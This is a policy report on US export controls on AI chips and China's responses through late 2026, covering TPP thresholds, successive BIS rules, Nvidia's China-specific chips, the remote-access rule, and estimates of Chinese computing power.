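# Export controls and the divergence of Chinese and Western AI

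## What the restrictions cover and what divergence means

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the processors used to train and run large AI models, and of the machines that make those processors. It does this through export controls, which forbid sending a product, software or technology to certain places or buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on its Entity List, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. American developers have also limited who may use their models since 2024, and the US government has more recently limited access to American models too. China has in turn limited imports of American chips, and it has its own rules for what content models may produce for the public.

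According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the long-term aim of the chip rules is to keep Chinese companies from obtaining the computing power for frontier models (the most capable models of their time), whether for military or civilian use. Whether the rules are also splitting AI into a Chinese and a Western kind depends on what "split" means. The word has at least four possible meanings here, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what goes into a model.

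### What a frontier model needs

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or GPU, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. Its relevant chips belong to two successive generations, Hopper (the H100, H200, H800 and H20) and the newer Blackwell (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300). The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing models for Ascend chips, describes one of them, the 910B2, as having 24 cores, each with one unit for multiplying tables and two for simpler operations on long rows of numbers. All the cores share high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast, stacked memory beside the processor. Without it, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

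Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that pass intermediate results to one another, so the links between chips matter almost as much as the chips themselves. Good links can partly make up for weak chips. Kyle Chan, a China analyst who testified before a committee of the US Congress in April 2026, expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's. But *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) also notes that Huawei joins many of its chips into systems that offer strong total performance but use more electricity. Developers call the total computing power they have or use "compute", and measure it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.

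Programs use the chips through a layer of software, CUDA on Nvidia's chips and CANN on Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how Ascend chips run models written in PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models: an adapter translates each PyTorch operation into a CANN routine, and CANN supplies the compiler, the library of operations and the channel through which chips exchange results. vLLM, a popular program for serving models to users, needs a separate Ascend version that replaces large parts of the original and only partly matches the CUDA version. Changing chips therefore takes engineering time even when the new chips are good.

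AI development also depends on data, skilled people, electricity and money. China is not obviously short of skilled people or electricity. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American developers warn of a power bottleneck. Money may be more of a constraint, as discussed below.

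### Which of these a government can restrict

Physical goods with few makers are the easiest to control. Chips are one example, and US rules list high-bandwidth memory as a separate controlled item. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and Chinese chip factories cannot buy them. The factories have to repeat the printing step with older equipment, and Chan reports that this sharply lowers the share of usable chips and raises the cost of each.

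US rules identify the chips they cover partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. BIS's November 2026 rule for data centres with Chinese customers applies above a total TPP of 12,000,000, which is equivalent to 750 such chips.

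That rule concerns a service, and services are harder to restrict under laws written for goods. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting them, without receiving the chips themselves. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity this way, since the supplier ships nothing to the customer. As a result, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies in the mid-2020s could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips but apparently could rent time on them in neighbouring countries.

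Trained models are even odder things to control, because a model is a file. A government can require a licence to send an unpublished model abroad, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have done so for closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). It can also bar developers from serving certain customers. But once a developer has published a model, the government cannot use licensing to recall the copies. Much the same is true of published research and open-source software. Governments can control people's expertise only in part. US rules restrict technical support for China's advanced chip industry, but they cannot do much about researchers who trained and work in China.

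Export controls act directly on only a few of the inputs to AI development, chiefly chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Any effect on models' outputs or on how carefully developers test them must be indirect.

### From training to use

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. The developer sets them at random, then adjusts them over a vast body of text until the model predicts that text well. This is training in the narrow sense, and it requires many chips working together for weeks or months. In post-training, the next stage, the developer shapes how the model answers, refuses and acts, for example by rewarding some responses over others. Running the finished model uses compute with every answer, so a popular service needs many chips long after training has ended. A developer can use different chips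 for each stage, so "trained on Nvidia" or "runs on Huawei" may not describe all three.

The developer then decides whether to publish the weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model (an open-weight model), or keep them and sell access through its own service (a closed model). Chan describes most top American models as closed, and open release as the strategy of many Chinese firms. American exceptions include Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model decides how to monitor it and who can use it. Closing a model does not fully protect what it has learned, because another model can be trained on its outputs alone, a technique called distillation.

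In this report, model values are the stable tendencies in what a model asserts, refuses, recommends and judges right or wrong, whether or not the model has convictions. Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests on models.

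### Four senses of divergence

With these terms in place, "Chinese and Western AI are diverging" could mean any of the following:

- Separation: the two sides use different inputs, such as other chips, other software or other data.
- Lag: one side reaches a given capability later than the other.
- Difference of method: scarcity leads one side to other model designs or other release policies.
- Difference of conduct: the models say other things, or their developers take other precautions.

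None of these implies another. For example, American developers are separated at the level of chips. Google trains its models on TPUs, which it designs itself, while many other American developers use Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face (2026), the company behind the main site for sharing open models, found this pattern in an audit of the site's 4,000 most-downloaded models. This separation exists within one country, and it doesn't show whether Google is ahead or behind or what its models will refuse to do.

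Lag does not require separation either. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800 for its V3 and R1 models, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with the US rules of the time (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). A developer can use the same maker's chips and the same software as its rivals and still fall behind because it has fewer chips or started later. In April 2026 Chan put the Chinese lag at "several months or more". Even if that lag closed, we could not infer that the two sides were using the same inputs.

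Chinese and Western methods often differ only in degree. DeepSeek has designed a form of attention (the step in which a model relates each word to the others) that needs less computation and memory, and other Chinese developers have adopted it. Such a design doesn't depend on Chinese chips, and it may well shrink the lag. Chinese and American developers both work hard on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Chan claims only that efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

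Two models can share their chips, design and date and still differ in conduct. For example, a developer could post-train one set of published weights twice, once to give Beijing's account of Taiwan and once to give Washington's. Conversely, two models with no input in common could refuse the same requests. Chan cites tests by CAISI and others in which Chinese models "lag behind" American ones in resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. This is a difference of conduct, though "lag behind" can make it sound like one of capability. A developer may know how to build a safeguard and decide not to spend money on it, in which case catching up in capability would not remove the difference.

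None of this shows whether one kind of divergence causes another. A developer with few chips may use fewer of them for safety tests, for example, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### Three cases

DeepSeek's V4 family seems to involve both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Mahadik (2026) reports in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that a research group found traces of Blackwell chips in the family's published weights. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training the same family on Huawei's Ascend. Whether Chinese AI has separated from Western hardware therefore has to be established for each stage of development. Neither finding shows whether Chinese models lag behind Western ones or behave differently.

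Cursor, an American coding tool, has used Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as the base for a model of its own. The product's nationality therefore does not show where its inputs came from. The network-equipment maker Cisco (2026) makes the general point that a publisher's home country does not establish technical independence. The new model's behavior also depends partly on what the American company changed.

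The third case is an American chatbot that cannot legally serve the public in China because it lacks the approval Chinese rules require. This is a closed market, which fits none of the four senses. It might lead to differences in conduct as each side's developers train for their own users and regulators. The market would stay closed even if Washington lifted every chip control.

### Which differences come from the controls

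The last case raises the question of which differences between Chinese and Western AI come from export controls, and which come from Chinese law, market position or company choice and would exist without the controls. This question applies to the rest of the report.

Chan attributes the shortage of compute to the export controls, weaker domestic chips, and limited capital. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, plans to spend more than $53 billion over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. It seems safe to say that Chinese developers would have less compute than American ones even with free trade in chips. It is hard to tell how much less, because the controls also discourage investment by giving investors less reason to fund a company that cannot buy the best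 chips.

Open release is harder to attribute to the export controls. Jin and colleagues examined how often developers copied public code repositories for language models to work on them, around the dates of major US policy events. Copying rose by 0.143 per repository per week for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The American figure serves as a check, since a worldwide surge of interest should have raised both. It does not rule out something specific to China in the same weeks, such as a popular domestic release, and Jin and colleagues claim only an association. They also trace Chinese policy in favour of open and collaborative innovation back to 2015, seven years before the chip controls. Companies that enter a market late also have commercial reasons to give their products away.

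China's effort to make its own chips also predates the controls. Chan dates the founding of SMIC, one of China's two largest chip factories, to 2000 and a national plan for leadership in semiconductors to 2014, but he says American restrictions pushed the effort "into high gear". If he is right, one has to ask whether a difference would exist without the controls, and also whether it would be as large or have come as soon.

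The controls themselves have moved in both directions, which complicates any comparison of before and after:

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of the most powerful training chips and of chipmaking equipment, one month before OpenAI launches ChatGPT, a double shock for Chinese developers in the account of Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek*.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the rules to close loopholes, as the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) report.
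- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing for chips and some closed model weights; in May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it.
- January 2026: BIS moves certain chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, under conditions that the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes as strict.
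- June 2026: The US government stops the American developer Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable 5 models to people who are not US nationals, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*.
- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, adds licence requirements for chips going to five more countries, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

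## Restrictions on chips by Washington and Beijing

BIS controls AI chips by technical description rather than by name, and a chip that fits the description needs a licence for export to China. On its list of controlled goods, AI chips fall under entry 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. The controls also cover chips made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. BIS claims authority over these chips through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), such a chip remains subject to US rules after a foreign company builds it into a board or server.

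### Calculating a chip's TPP

These descriptions rely mainly on TPP, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia rates its A100, from the generation before Hopper, at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, slightly above the limit of 4,800 that BIS set in October 2022. The H100 performs about 989 trillion such operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

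Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying the speed by the bit length corrects for this. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate, so both formats give a result of about 15,800. If the formats give different results, BIS counts the highest. It ignores the doubled speeds in many product sheets, which apply only when the chip can skip zeros.

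TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance, so two chips with the same TPP can differ greatly in how fast they fetch data from memory or exchange results with other chips.

### Chips that Nvidia designed to pass

According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023), the October 2022 rule was meant to limit the development and production in China of certain semiconductors and the equipment for making them. An AI chip needed a licence under the rule only if it both reached a processing performance of 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

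The A100 met both conditions, with links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic performance but links of 400 gigabytes a second. It then made the H800, a version of the H100 with links of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the limit. The link condition made some sense, since slow links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together. But the H800 was still a strong training chip, as DeepSeek's use of it for V3 suggests.

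BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, and the A800 and H800 now needed one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg give 17 November 2023 as the effective date. BIS also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a manufacturer could have sold several small chips, each below 4,800, for the buyer to join together. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Below these thresholds, exporters to China had to obtain a licence or at least notify BIS in advance if a chip had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

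Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, passed all of these tests. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, just under 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the October 2022 rule | Licence for China under the October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
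| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | No | No |

Although Nvidia always had something to sell to Chinese buyers, the 2023 limits reduced the arithmetic performance they could get far more than the 2022 limits had. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, which made it a poor chip for training. It was rather good for running finished models, though, because it has faster memory than the H100, and a model that is answering users spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

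### Memory, chip factories and the Diffusion Rule

BIS published two more rules on 2 December 2024 and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, aiming to impair China's production of advanced semiconductors for weapons and AI, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). BIS's abstract lists new controls on "certain high bandwidth memory important for advanced computing". Entry 3A090.c covers this memory when it is sold separately and its transfer speed exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. South Korean and American companies make nearly all such memory, so Huawei lost its lawful suppliers for the Ascend line, but Nvidia could still send China the memory inside an H20.

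A Chinese company could also design an AI chip and order it from a foreign factory such as TSMC while describing it as something else. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) revised the main chip entry to address this. Factories must now presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the factory can show otherwise in one of a few ways.

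The AI Diffusion Rule came in the same week and had a much wider reach. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to the rationing system of the Allied Powers in the First World War. It sorted countries into three groups:

- a US-led group with practically free access to American chips
- China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries, with no access
- dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, with a national cap on total TPP.

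The cap was about 790 million TPP per country up to 2027, or some 50,000 H100s. A company from the middle group that passed a security certification could obtain more than six times its whole country's cap. The rule also covered some model weights. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), but the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce it.

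Without the Diffusion Rule, which had required licences almost everywhere, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia needed one. BIS took a year to issue guidance that a company headquartered in China needs a licence even when it buys through a foreign subsidiary. Financial Express' *US closes loophole that may have let advanced Nvidia, AMD AI chips* adds that the guidance let data centres keep using chips they already had. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it by letter that it needed a licence.

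### The H20 in 2025

The US government had used the same kind of letter for the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 to China would require a licence, as would selling any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. BIS did not change the published limits, and the H20 still met the TPP limit, which does not account for memory speed or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

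In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. In August Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales to China. The legal basis for this was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payment is also hard to explain on security grounds alone, because it does not reduce any danger that selling chips such as the H20 to China poses to the United States. It makes more sense if officials thought the risk was small or uncertain and saw the licences as something they could trade.

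### The licence terms for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump made a much larger concession, saying that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100 and nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, with more and faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. BIS would now review each application, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It set these limits to fit existing chips, whereas Nvidia had designed chips to fit the limits in 2022 and 2023. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls just inside the new limit.

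Applicants had to meet several conditions, which the text in the Federal Register and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) set out:

- Exports must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the volume of that product shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
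- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

A presidential proclamation of 14 January added a 25% tariff on imports of such chips intended for customers outside the United States, as Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains. The tariff applies to sales to China because the testing condition requires the chips to enter the United States first. Without that condition, Nvidia could ship them straight to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. The government thus collects a larger share than the 15% it had agreed for the H20, without taxing an export.

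Under the 50% cap, if US customers receive 200,000 units of a chip, Chinese customers may receive up to 100,000. The Chinese allowance could shrink as US customers move on to newer chips, depending on the period over which BIS counts units.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that sales under these conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Blackwell chips and the even newer Rubin chips remained barred.

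### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent barred chips in other countries. BIS addressed this in a 132-page rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, released on 16 November 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, a form that lets an agency skip much of the normal rulemaking process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

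Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing therefore counts as Chinese.

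About 760 H100s reach the limit of 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), since each has a TPP of 15,800. The number is the same for the H200. The Vanguard USA cites a figure of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch, which matches a TPP rounded up to 16,000. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of roughly 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit.

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which amount to some 32 million TPP, nearly three times the limit. But the limit applies to capacity at any one time, not to hours of use, and DeepSeek put the whole V3 run at about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company renting 750 H100s around the clock would use that many in a little over five months, without its supplier needing a licence under this section. The limit therefore seems to leave room for a slower training run of V3's size, which impressed the industry at the end of 2024. It leaves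 much less room for frontier training in 2026, or for serving a popular model to millions of users.

Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Splitting the chips between sites does not help, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work over a network.
- A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after buying its chips needs authorisation at that point.
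- Building the chips into a foreign product does not take them outside the rule, however small their share of its value.
- Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also reaches a non-Chinese customer that trains or provides models for a Chinese company.
- If a data centre will not give its supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

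The commentary leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as applying to access for "a" company from a restricted country, while Holland & Knight write of access for such "entities". If a data centre rents 300 H100s to each of three Chinese customers, that is about 4.7 million TPP each and 14 million in all, so the licence requirement depends on how BIS counts them. Morrison Foerster advise companies to address the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments.

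A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. BIS will consider each country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions among preapproved companies. This requirement is less new because, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries as well as adding the five.

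The exemptions are narrow, but one may matter a good deal commercially. A data centre may exceed the limit if it files a report with BIS and provides the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content to users. A Chinese shopping or video company can therefore keep renting chips to recommend products or videos to its foreign users, but it cannot train a language model on the same chips. In the five countries, companies with US headquarters or a US parent need no licence for their own data centres if the exporter reports the chips, quantities and users every month. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

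Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. These restrictions would apply to future deliveries of chips, which BIS clearly has the power to stop. Its power over the rental itself is less clear, given its earlier advice on such services. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority.

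Since October 2023, BIS regulations have required a licence for chips "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS states that these words always covered a data centre abroad if a Chinese company was the buyer or was remotely using more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that read the words more narrowly to report their violations. National Law Review treats this as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls the assertions "significant but contestable". A court may have to decide. In the meantime, the operator of a data centre in Malaysia with one large Chinese tenant has reason to worry about its compliance in 2024 as well as in 2027.

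The rule also makes it harder for factories to rebut the presumption about advanced chips if the designer or its parent company is in one of the listed countries. Holland & Knight points out that this affects designers in Israel, an American ally. The rule formally removes the Diffusion Rule's framework.

None of these licence requirements is a ban, since BIS will review applications case by case. Their severity depends on how many licences it grants, which nobody outside the government could know in the first weeks. WilmerHale see signs of disagreement within the government, because BIS (2026) describes the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The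 Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

### China's limits on American chips

Beijing began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 soon after Washington allowed sales to resume. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden means of tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that it did. The worry had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed that exported chips should report their location. In August, according to press reports, Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

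Chinese policy on the H200 has been more selective. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Officials wanted companies to put Chinese processors first for running models. In November, Reuters reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, published by CNA, that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland.

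The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter to 25 October 2026. According to Reuters, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China at the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. At the earlier price, about $37,500 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy some 64,000 chips, which is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would have cost over $22 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or had sold them in other quarters, or the sources were counting something else. The reports do not say who owns the chips. There is better evidence that Beijing was holding back large imports than there is for the 600,000 figure, since three people confirmed the restriction and the tripled price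 also suggests it.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the previous chief executive, Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of exports to China, had resigned the week before, and that Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls. The halt might therefore reflect caution towards Washington, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop shipping, because its chips were stuck at the border. Washington had not withdrawn its permission, so the halt does not count as a new US restriction.

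Chinese companies have also turned to weaker chips that need no US licence. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards may not all be delivered. In September 2025, according to press reports, China's internet regulator told large companies to cancel their orders for an earlier card of this kind.

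A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the November rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of US law against companies in other countries (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), but did not say what they would be.

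### Why each government refuses a trade the other permits

By late 2026, Washington was willing to let Chinese companies buy H200s, but Beijing was mostly unwilling to let them in. Washington wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting Blackwell chips, while Beijing defended the practice. Much of this follows from the two effects of a chip sale. When Alibaba buys an H200, it can train and run better models this year. It also buys one fewer chip from Huawei, which then has less money, and less feedback from a demanding customer, for improving its next chip.

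Washington wants to prevent the first effect and welcomes the second. Huang had argued for years that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. As a compromise, the H200 policy permits a chip two generations behind Nvidia's best, in limited numbers, in the hope that Chinese developers will keep writing programs for CUDA. The argument is weakest where computing power is scarcest, because a company that cannot get enough chips will buy the H200s and all the Ascends it can find. The sale then adds to China's computing power and takes little business from Huawei.

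Beijing has to weigh the same two effects, with the gains and losses reversed. Its reported distinction between training and running models seems reasonable. It would let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips don't yet match them, and reserve the larger and steadier demand from running models for domestic suppliers. The H20 episode gave Beijing another reason to favor those suppliers. Washington stopped H20 sales by letter in April 2025 and allowed them again in July for a fee, so a Chinese company that relies on American chips has to consider that Washington could stop sales again. Kessler's stated aim of strengthening the American ecosystem also gives Beijing little reason to want more American chips.

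Beijing's defence of rented chips is harder to explain this way, because a Chinese company that rents Blackwells in Malaysia may also buy fewer Ascends. Chinese factories may be unable to meet demand anyway, in which case renting takes few sales from them. Or Beijing may object mainly to a foreign government deciding what Chinese companies can rent, regardless of what Beijing itself would have decided.

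Since the middle of 2025, the number of American chips in China has been a poor measure of what the US controls have caused, because Beijing has restricted the chips too. Blackwell chips are absent from lawful trade because of Washington's restrictions. The shortage of H200s in 2026 is largely due to Beijing, and would probably have continued even if BIS had dropped all its conditions. The US controls have surely added to Beijing's anxiety about dependence, but China's plans for its own semiconductor industry are older than the controls, so at least some of its reluctance to rely on American chips might have appeared without them.

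## Where Chinese developers get their computing power

Chinese developers can buy American chips legally, buy chips smuggled into China, rent chips in data centres abroad, or use chips from Chinese companies. Chinese chips supply far from all of this computing power, so Chinese and Western developers are not building on separate hardware. Nobody knows the exact share from each source, because smuggled sales go unreported and cloud companies seldom name their customers.

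### Estimates of the total

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip with half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100-equivalent, regardless of its memory or its links to other chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's total from all four sources at 4.6 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

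Other estimates are lower. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that the true figure lay between 1.8 and 4.8 million. A companion piece, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached almost the same total by adding up computing workloads instead of chips. It estimates that running everything from chatbots to surveillance and video recommendation would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle much of the time, so at 55% use China would need about 431,000. Training adds another 128,000, bringing the minimum to roughly 558,000. The analysis then multiplies this figure by five, on the assumption that only 20% of all installed chips are working at a given moment. Its plausible range for that share, 10% to 30%, gives totals from 1.9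 to 5.6 million, so the agreement between the two pieces is weaker support than it looks.

A Chinese forecast gives a roughly similar figure. The market researcher IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect the country to have 2,576.5 exaflops of AI computing power in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. An exaflop is a million trillion operations a second. If the forecast refers to 16-bit operations, that equals about 2.6 million H100s. The Institute for Progress total is 3.6 million without rented capacity, so the two estimates of computing power inside China differ by about a million chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that worldwide sales of advanced AI chips from 2022 through 2025 totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents.

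### American chips: bought, diverted and rented

Legal purchases have brought in many chips but relatively little computing power. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) counts about a million Nvidia chips delivered legally to China in 2024, compared with 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. If nearly all the Nvidia chips were H20s, which have 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, they were equivalent to only about 150,000 H100s. This conversion understates their value for running trained models.

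The H200 could have changed this. King reports that US licences allowed up to 75,000 per customer, so the ten approved buyers could have bought up to 750,000 in total. But Beijing held back most of the imports, and Nvidia's sales in the quarter to October 2026 suggest that only about 64,000 chips were sold.

Smuggled chips probably added more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would have been roughly a third of the country's total at that time. Epoch also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $37,500 a chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy some 85,000 chips, about an eighth of the median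 estimate. The gap is therefore stronger evidence that smuggling happens than that Epoch's estimate of its scale is right, though Malaysia is only one route.

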